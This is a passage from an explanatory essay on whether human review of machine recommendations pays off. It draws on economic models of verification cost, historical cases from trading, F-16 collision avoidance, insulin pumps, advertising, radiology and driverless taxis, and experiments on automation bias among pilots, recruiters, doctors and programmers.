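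Catalini and colleagues describe a similar dilemma between countries. In their model, each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability growth, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the payoff leaves out the damage an accident would do to the country itself. A government that feared its own accidents enough might choose differently.

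### Who should make the final decision?

People may check less carefully when the machine is good, so the catch rate may not be fixed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this possibility in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapting a 1997 model of authority inside firms by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

A firm wants to pick a project. Some projects are disastrous, so nobody will choose blindly. An employee can try to find out what each project is worth, and is more likely to succeed by working harder. An AI finds out with a fixed probability and no effort. The employee's favourite project differs slightly from the firm's, whereas the AI always picks what is best for the firm. The firm gives the final decision to either the employee or the AI, and the one that decides follows the other's recommendation if it has found nothing itself.

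The employee works less hard when the AI decides, because the work is more likely to be wasted, and in either arrangement works less hard as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". To put numbers on it, suppose that the firm's favourite project pays it 100 and the employee's favourite pays it 90, that the employee gets half as much from the firm's favourite as from their own, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. Their formulas then give these average payoffs to the firm:

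| AI's chance of finding the answer | AI decides | Employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 90 |
| 60% | 74.4 | 81 |
| 95% | 95.2 | 92.4 |

A mediocre AI leaves the firm worse off than no AI, because the employee cuts back their effort by more than the AI contributes. This is partly because the example assumes that an employee working alone always succeeds. The firm should leave the decision to the employee if it has the 60% AI, but hand it to the AI if it has the 95% one.

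When the AI decides, the employee can rescue a decision only if the AI has found nothing and the employee has found something. The chance of a rescue is the product of those two chances, and both shrink as the AI improves. In this example, rescues drop from 16% of decisions to 0.25%. The value of review in the review inequality could shrink in a similar way. If a tenfold fall in errors also made the reviewer a tenth as likely to catch one, a review originally worth $18 would be worth 18 cents.

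Athey and colleagues conclude that a profit-seeking firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could get, or even one whose choices annoy the employee, so that the employee keeps making an effort. The firm would still give a perfect AI the final decision. In the basic model, the AI sometimes finds nothing but never mistakes a bad project for a good one. Because the employee only fills gaps and has no errors to catch, the model probably undervalues checking.

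### Checking as the scarce resource

In most of these examples the price of a review is a fixed $5. Catalini and colleagues try to explain where the price comes from. They set the cost of verifying a task equal to

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost because the person who approved the decision is responsible for it throughout, even if they read the proposal in an hour. Experience helps because an expert can foresee how a plan is likely to turn out. But experts also earn higher wages, and if wages rise faster than experience, better reviewers cost more per check.

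A firm verifies a task if checking it costs less than the firm's "verification budget", the most it is willing to pay for the check. That budget plays the same role as p × c × L in the review inequality. It grows when the firm is liable for more of the harm, and shrinks when the agents are better behaved. Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more than the budget to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to let agents act unchecked. They expect this zone to grow as computing gets cheaper and human attention doesn't.

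They expect expert reviewers to stay where failures are expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but even there to check samples instead of everything.

This argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the size of the zone. The zone grows only if checking stays slow while agents get faster. They acknowledge that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is far easier to check than to do, and that better monitoring tools could lower the cost of checking other work. If those tools improve as fast as the agents do, the zone may not grow.

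### Where the inequality fails

A user has to know the error rate to apply the inequality, and a clean record gives only a rough upper limit. Lonkar cites an approximation called the rule of three, under which n independent trials without an error let one be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 500 flawless recommendations, the rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors that cost $2,000 each is worth $10.80 per action, but at 0.1% the same reviewer is worth $1.80. The record is compatible with both rates, but a review that costs $5 is worthwhile only at the higher one.

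Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 cases without an error. By the same formula, showing a rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million. A user who stops all review also loses the most direct way to notice a change in the error rate.

Errors may also happen all at once. If 1,000 copies of a program each act once a day, and 1% of actions go wrong independently at $2,000 an error, the firm loses about $20,000 a day. If instead all the copies fail together on one day in a hundred, the average loss is the same, but the bad day costs $2 million. A firm with $500,000 can't lose more than that, so a reviewer who stops 90% of the errors saves it an average of only $3 an action instead of $18. Since review costs $5 an action, the firm drops it, and other people bear the losses the firm can't pay.

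However, shared errors can be easier to find. On a day when every copy fails, a reviewer who checks 50 actions with only a 13.6% chance of spotting each error will almost certainly spot at least one, and can then stop the rest. This works only if the errors take effect slowly enough to stop and the reviewer doesn't overlook them all for the same reason. Catalini and colleagues worry that the second condition might not hold when one AI checks another, because similar systems may share blind spots. The firm would then mistake a high approval rate for safety.

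Errors that agents share can also distort whole markets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. In a large market, the mistakes cancel out if they are independent and average to zero, so prices still reflect what people want. If the agents are all biased towards the same marketplace, prices are distorted, even for people who never used an agent. A user who decides whether to drop review by comparing their own costs and losses would not count this effect on others.

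Finally, reviewers learn by doing the work. In the simplest version of Catalini and colleagues' model, experience comes from doing tasks or practising them in simulation, and fades at a constant rate. If people do half as much of both, their experience eventually falls by half and, at the same wage, each check costs twice as much. A firm that gives its junior work to an agent saves money now, but the resulting shortage of experienced reviewers comes years later and partly affects other firms. But reviewers' corrections are also training data that helps the AI make fewer errors, which makes later reviews less valuable.

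## Where has machine advice been connected to automatic action before?

If costly reviewers push people towards automatic action, the effects should already be visible in fields where computers gave advice first. In securities trading, chess, fighter aircraft, diabetes care and advertising, people later let the computer act. Radiologists and drivers kept making decisions themselves for much longer.

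Such cases can show what drove the change and what happened to errors afterwards, but not how common the change is, because people rarely write about systems that have only given advice for forty years. A fairer test would list the advisory systems in use in, say, 1990 and count how many act on their own today.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer. But accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved, so they can't show whether pilots improve safety overall.

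### Securities trading

In the late 1970s the options trader Thomas Peterffy used a computer to work out what options were worth, then carried the printed figures onto the floor of a New York exchange. By 1983 his traders had handheld computers, but they still made every trade themselves. In 1987 his staff connected a computer to a Nasdaq terminal so that the computer could trade without them. When Nasdaq insisted that orders be typed on the keyboard, they built a machine with mechanical fingers to do the typing.

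The motive was speed, since a mispriced option is worth money only to whoever trades on it first.

The best-known accident came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, reconstructs it:

1. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market, and a technician missed one of them.
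2. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched it on.
3. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again.
4. When the market opened, the eighth server went on sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

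In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and cost Knight over $460 million.

Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising, because a firm with so few humans in the loop will struggle to work out what has gone wrong. The SEC's account supports only part of this, because Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Its systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff then watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. When the technicians acted, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set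 off Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Suppose such a check costs $100 and catches 90% of faults like this one. By the review inequality, it pays for itself if more than about one installation in four million would otherwise lose $460 million. Reviewing the software that made the trades would therefore have been well worth the cost, even though reviewing each trade was impractical.

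Regulators had already stopped expecting a person to approve each order. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit, and requires their chief executives to certify those controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight bore most of the loss, but some fell on other investors, who bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC also credits automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs, which benefit investors every day.

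### Chess teams

Chess players usually have time to think, so teams handed decisions to computers for better play rather than speed. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first prominent match with computer help in León in 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament that grandmasters with their own computers also entered. The amateurs still helped by choosing among the programs, but within a few years human partners were making the computers' play worse.

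Mistakes became rarer as people became less involved, and players could easily test this by having a program compete alone against a program with a human partner. Few users of a planning tool can run a similar test.

Ordinary chess tournaments ban computer help, and people still enter and watch them because they want to see what humans will play. The program took over only where the aim was to find the best move.

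### Ground-collision warnings in the F-16

The US Air Force decided to let a computer take the controls of the F-16 fighter mainly because of safety rather than competition. Pilots were flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they had blacked out or lost their bearings, and these crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Engineers had first tried warning the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the research programme, told Air Force Magazine that they had put six different warning systems on the aircraft, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often got warnings too early, found them annoying, and ignored them or switched them off.

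Research on automatic recovery dates to the 1980s, but a serious effort to field it began only in 2007, after the Pentagon ordered the services to tackle the main causes of accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that resulted entered service in September 2014. It uses a digital terrain map and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then gives control back to the pilot.

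The system's timing avoids most conflicts with the pilot. In test flights, pilots didn't want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, too late for a pilot to recover without help. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, quotes a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The computer acts without human review only once there is no time for review to help. Pilots can still override the system. They can also pull harder than it does, as the first pilot it saved did.

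Newer F-16s needed only a software change to connect the computer to the controls, because a digital flight computer already moved their control surfaces. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers and needed new processors first.

The system has saved lives, although the counts differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page by one of its developers, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of Lockheed's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed's page still describes 2020 as the future, so its count is probably out of date. These figures also count rescues,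 not the accident rate, the measure by which the six warning systems had failed. But the system waits so long to act that few of these aircraft could have recovered without it. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes have to work out their own insulin doses, day and night. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over time, and too much can make them lose consciousness within hours. A pump and a continuous glucose sensor make this easier, but the wearer still has to read the sensor and adjust the pump.

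Patients and their families were the first to connect dosing advice to automatic delivery. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand built a system that monitored glucose and helped with decisions about insulin doses. According to the project history of OpenAPS, the open-source effort that grew out of it, they turned the system into a closed loop in autumn 2013. (*Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* gives the date as 2014.) In a closed loop, software reads the sensor, calculates a dose, tells the pump to deliver it and starts again. This is a small-scale version of Tallinn's master program. The patients' slogan was "We are not waiting", and *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes such patients as a driving force towards full automation. They wanted more sleep and had no competitors, which supports Gwern's claim that people will often choose action over advice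 even without pressure from rivals.

Manufacturers automated insulin pumps in smaller steps. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes how pumps were first designed to stop delivering insulin when glucose fell too low, and then to stop when software predicted that it would. In September 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system that also raised the dose, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. This order was cautious because nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it.

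The trials come close to testing the execution step alone. In the longest randomised trial that Boughton and Hovorka review, 168 people aged 14 or over used a sensor and a pump for six months. For some of them an algorithm called Control-IQ adjusted the dose, and the others adjusted it themselves:

| | Algorithm adjusts | Person adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose in the target range | 71% | 59% |
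| Time with glucose too low | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The difference in the first row is nearly three hours a day, though about two percentage points of it existed at the start. Everyone finished the trial. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports that the improvement also lasted outside trials, where more than 9,000 users gained over 10 percentage points within two weeks and kept the gain for a year.

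*Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46 trials with 4,113 participants and found that the more advanced systems added about 24 percentage points of time in range compared with pump therapy. Those pumps had no integrated sensor, so part of the gain probably comes from better information rather than automatic action. The review also found signs that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished, and the overall effect on low glucose, the more immediate danger, was very uncertain. In type 2 diabetes, where fewer people need insulin, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain of 22 points across ten trials with 786 participants.

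Automation has also caused harm. The FDA warned people against using unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient had an accidental insulin overdose. Some users went back to managing their insulin themselves. In one study, a third of those who started on the MiniMed 670G insulin pump had stopped using its automatic mode within a year, partly because of its alarms and the calibration it required.

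Most systems also still need the wearer to tell the software about meals and exercise. The CLOSE-IT trial, described by Lal and colleagues, used an open-source system to test how much the meal announcements matter. After 12 weeks of announcing meals, half the participants stopped. Twelve weeks later, their glucose was in range 66% of the time, against 69% for those who had carried on, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for "no worse". Lal and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no commercial system was cleared to run without meal announcements, and in October Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, still described automated systems as relying on announcements. Bellini (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that a newer commercial algorithm had by then completed a feasibility trial with 24 adults in which announcing meals became optional.

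### Advertising recommendations

A business that advertises through Google chooses search terms, writes advertisements and sets bids, and Google recommends changes. In 2018 Google began writing suggested advertisements for some customers and running them after 14 days unless the customer objected. This is level 6 on the automation scale, with an unusually long time to veto. Google later let advertisers choose categories of recommendations for it to apply automatically, such as new search terms or bidding methods.

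Applying recommendations automatically spared advertisers the chore of reviewing them. Many small advertisers never looked at theirs, so the automatic changes may well have improved neglected accounts. Nobody needed the automation for speed, since most such changes can wait a day.

Advertising differs from the other cases in its incentives. A pilot or a diabetic who lets the machine act has chosen a system built to keep them alive. Google earns money when advertisers spend more, and advertisers pay even when a new search term brings in people who never buy anything. They can reverse a setting but can't recover what they have already spent. There is little independent evidence on the results. Google can measure clicks and reported sales in detail, but it can't easily tell whether a customer would have bought the product anyway, and only the advertiser knows whether the sale made a profit.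 Of these cases, advertising provides the weakest evidence that automatic execution reduced errors. Google also pushed for automatic execution more than advertisers did.

### Radiology and clinical decision support

Radiologists have had machine advice since 1998, when the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for them to recheck. Medicare paid extra for its use, and most US screening centres adopted it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such software, and found that radiologists detected cancer at the same rate either way. For much of this period the software wasn't good enough to give anyone a strong reason to replace radiologists with it.

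Newer software is better and has replaced some of the human work. In a Swedish screening trial of about 80,000 women that reported in 2023, software sorted mammograms by risk. A radiologist still read every scan, but most needed only one reader instead of the usual two. The reading workload fell by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers.

A few medical products work without a clinician reading the images. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Its maker accepted liability for its diagnoses. In 2022 a system called ChestLink got European approval to report on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists read the rest. Both systems work within narrow limits, since LumineticsCore refers patients but doesn't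 treat them, and ChestLink acts alone only on the images where its confidence is highest, much like the sorting schemes that save reviewers for unusual cases.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years, but five years later hospitals were still hiring them. One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Another is that errors take a long time to show up. A missed tumour may be found two years later or in another hospital, and a firm that wanted to prove its software safe without a human reader would need to follow many thousands of patients.

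Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs, and doctors dismiss a large share of the warnings, as F-16 pilots did. The Air Force responded by letting the computer act. Hospitals mostly haven't, with good reason, because many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient, and automatically cancelling every prescription the system questions would stop a lot of proper treatment. Automatic action helps only when the advice people ignore is good. In the Air Force's case, pilots ignored good warnings but the system also gave bad ones, so the Air Force had to eliminate nearly all false alarms before letting the computer take control.

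### From Google Maps to driverless taxis

Karnofsky's favourite planning tool, Google Maps, appeared in 2005. It had effects that no user had approved, even though people were still doing the driving. Gwern describes drivers who follow its directions as "appendages" of the tool, and points out that their combined choices change the traffic it predicts. If thousands of drivers each review and accept the route that is quickest for them, they can fill a side street and make everyone's journey longer.

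Google started a driverless car project in 2009, two years before Karnofsky told Tallinn that nobody reasonable would be tempted to connect a route planner to a car. But Karnofsky was right that it wasn't easy. The project, later renamed Waymo, opened a taxi service without drivers to the general public in Phoenix only in October 2020. The master program that Tallinn had called "trivial" took more than a decade and billions of dollars in this case, because engineers already able to plan routes first had to build a machine that could see, steer and brake in the driver's place.

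The service then grew quickly, and in April 2025 Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities. That year its researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, in which its cars had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places. The company produced the analysis, but much of the underlying crash data is public, and the difference is large. Driverless taxis therefore look like another case in which automatic execution prevents injuries.

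A driverless taxi run by its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have known that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

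Waymo still uses people as advisers. A car in a confusing situation can request help from a remote worker, but the car's software determines what to do with the answer.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why people gave up review in some fields sooner than in others.

| Field | Time available for review | Can someone undo the action? | When do errors show? | Who bears most of the loss? |
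|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Fractions of a second | Only by trading again, often at a loss | Within minutes | The firm |
| Chess teams | Usually minutes | No | By the end of the game | The team |
| Ground collision | Under a second | Yes | At once | The pilot |
| Insulin | Minutes, day and night | No, but later doses can compensate | Within hours | The wearer |
| Advertising | Days | Yes, except for money spent | Days or weeks | The advertiser |
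| Mammograms | Minutes to days | A second look can correct it, if it comes in time | Sometimes after years | The patient |
| Driving | Fractions of a second | No | At once, but serious ones are rare | Passengers, other road users and the operator |

Speed explains why action became automatic in trading, where human review would limit how fast the whole process could run (Amdahl's law), and in the F-16, where there is no time for review. It doesn't explain why advertisers gave up review when they had days to check each change, or why drivers kept making split-second decisions themselves for decades.

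Whether an action can be undone doesn't predict much about whether people will automate it, either. Closed-loop systems deliver insulin automatically, even though nobody can remove it afterward. Designers dealt with this by limiting what the machine could do at first, for instance by letting it withhold insulin but not add any.

Machine advice has tended to be connected to automatic action where results are quick and undisputed. A glucose sensor shows within hours whether a dose was right, and a chess team knows the result by the end of the game. Radiologists wait much longer to learn what they missed. Fast results let engineers improve the software sooner and let users see when it performs better than they do. Driverless taxis also fit this pattern because a crash is obvious, although serious crashes are so rare that it took tens of millions of miles to show that the cars were safer.

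Who is harmed by mistakes seems to affect how well automatic action works more than when it is adopted. The Air Force and the patients who built their own insulin systems were protecting themselves or their own people, and they have good evidence of benefit. Advertising platforms pass most of the cost of a bad recommendation to their customers, and the evidence of benefit there is poor.

But with seven cases and four features, some pattern was bound to turn up. Differences in software quality or the need for a regulator's approval would explain the cases about as well. The idea about quick results would deserve more trust if a prediction based on it came true. For example, it implies that programs that reorder stock or control a building's heating will lose their human reviewers well before programs that recommend whom to hire or release from prison, even if all are equally accurate.

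## Why do people accept recommendations that are wrong?

People who review recommendations about whom to hire or release from prison are useful only if they catch the bad recommendations. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often reviewers do this by mixing wrong advice with right advice. Catch rates differ widely between experiments, but many people accept wrong advice even when they have everything they need to see that it is wrong.

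Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, called an error of commission, as when a driver follows a route planner onto a closed road. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, called an error of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Someone reviewing a plan can make either error, by approving a bad step or by failing to notice that a necessary one is missing.

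### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge moved into the red. Half also had a program that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the map and gauges were always accurate but that the program sometimes made mistakes.

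Out of 100 events, the program failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students who had the program missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the program also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and caught only about 35% of them, although the correct information was on their screens.

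The program still helped students, who handled 88.67 events correctly with it and 83.68 without it. But a machine that always followed the program would have handled 88 correctly. Students with the program corrected about 5.6 of its 12 mistakes but made about five of their own on events where it was right.

They also underestimated the program's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the program had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

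These were undergraduates earning course credit, but professional pilots make such errors too. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots describe their decisions in simulated flights, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that hadn't been there. So a reviewer who sincerely reports checking something may be mistaken.

### How attention and skill fade

People check recommendations less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI. They corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI.

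Advice can also change what people think they see. People who see a suggestion before forming an opinion end up closer to it than they would have otherwise, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from new AI software. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the software, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 45.5% for the most experienced. These results show that expertise protects people only partly from wrong suggestions, but the figures can't be applied to hospitals because real screening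 software would not normally go from a perfect record to being wrong 30% of the time.

Complacency sets in more slowly, as people watch a system less closely once it has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

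Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft. The main irony she described is that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves the hard parts, while also removing the practice that would help with them. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but by then they may have spent months only watching. They also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned from manual work, and that the next generation wouldn't have them.

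If a firm installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the person asked to check its decisions has no better standard to judge them by. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She also anticipated the economic argument against planning tools when she wrote that if an operator merely carries out the computer's instructions, the computer could just as well activate a more reliable device.

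Her paper is mostly reasoning from a few studies, and it doesn't estimate how fast any of this happens.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

If people check less when a tool is good, a better tool might not lead to better decisions. Athey and colleagues included this possibility in their model of the employee who falls "asleep at the wheel". Dell’Acqua tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter read 44 job applications, of which the last 32 counted, and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell’Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good at mathematics each person was. He randomly assigned the recruiters software of different quality, or none, and told those with software how accurate it was.

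| Software | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions by recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The clearest result, in the last column, is that recruiters with the weaker software spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better software. The evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance, and their advantage on a second measure, which gave credit for justified confidence, was only borderline significant.

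Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that even this advantage would replicate. He also points out that recruiters with the 85% software were right only 74% of the time, when following every recommendation would have made them right 85% of the time. The phrase "asleep at the wheel" obscures this underuse of the software. Even recruiters who knew that their software was right in more than 99% of cases rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

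*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

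The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to believe the AI.

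This strengthens the case for dropping human review. Once a tool is better than its reviewers, letting them make the final decision tends to lower average accuracy, even if their time is free. However, every mistake counts equally in average accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a few good recommendations may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster, and we can learn little about whether they would from an average over a few dozen routine decisions.

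### Doctors and programmers with language models

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 doctors each worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

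*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

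The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what people managed unaided.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what makes wrong advice convincing. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers with citations to textbooks, guidelines and case reports. The doctors judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

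In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which citations were supportive, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the citation generously. Either way, a source beside a wrong answer did not reliably help the doctors catch it.

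*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers did no better than chance at catching errors in a model's assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result is right. Some researchers have proposed that people review a model's assertions instead of all its code, because assertions are much shorter.

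In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model's assertion looks sensible, but it compares only numbers with different values. If a list contains the number 5 twice, the assertion ignores that pair, even though the two entries are zero apart, and can reject a correct result.

The 86 programmers in the experiment recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, roughly 4 out of 5, so their confidence did not indicate when they were likely to be wrong.

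### Rejecting good advice

The same programmers rejected 26% of the correct assertions, and in other experiments people also turned down help they needed. When the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched only 64% of the time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored only 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, even though the model by itself scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

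Algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to use advice from algorithms, and researchers have found that seeing a program make mistakes can cause it. This reluctance predates language models. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

People's stated attitudes are a poor guide to their behavior. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a 2025 survey of software developers in which 46% said they distrusted the output of AI tools and 33% said they trusted it, but 84% used the tools or planned to.

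People accept too much advice or reject too much because they can't tell good advice from bad. Which mistake does more damage depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a reviewer judges recommendations as well as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, and the tool errs 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the reviewer rejects 49 of the 100 wrong ones and 2,574 of the 9,900 right ones, so more than 98% of the rejections are mistaken. The reviewer makes the right decision about 74% of the time, while approving everything unread would be right 99% of the time.

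A reviewer in this position will soon learn that objecting is usually a waste of time. They will approve more recommendations, including more of the wrong ones. Some of what looks like laziness may therefore be a reasonable response to a good tool, though it is still dangerous if one of the 100 errors would be a catastrophe.

Experiments may therefore also overstate how often people catch errors. Half of the programmers' assertions were wrong, and so were 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists. People who meet one error in a thousand have much less reason to stay alert. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful than one with a written case.

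### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a process that feeds on itself:

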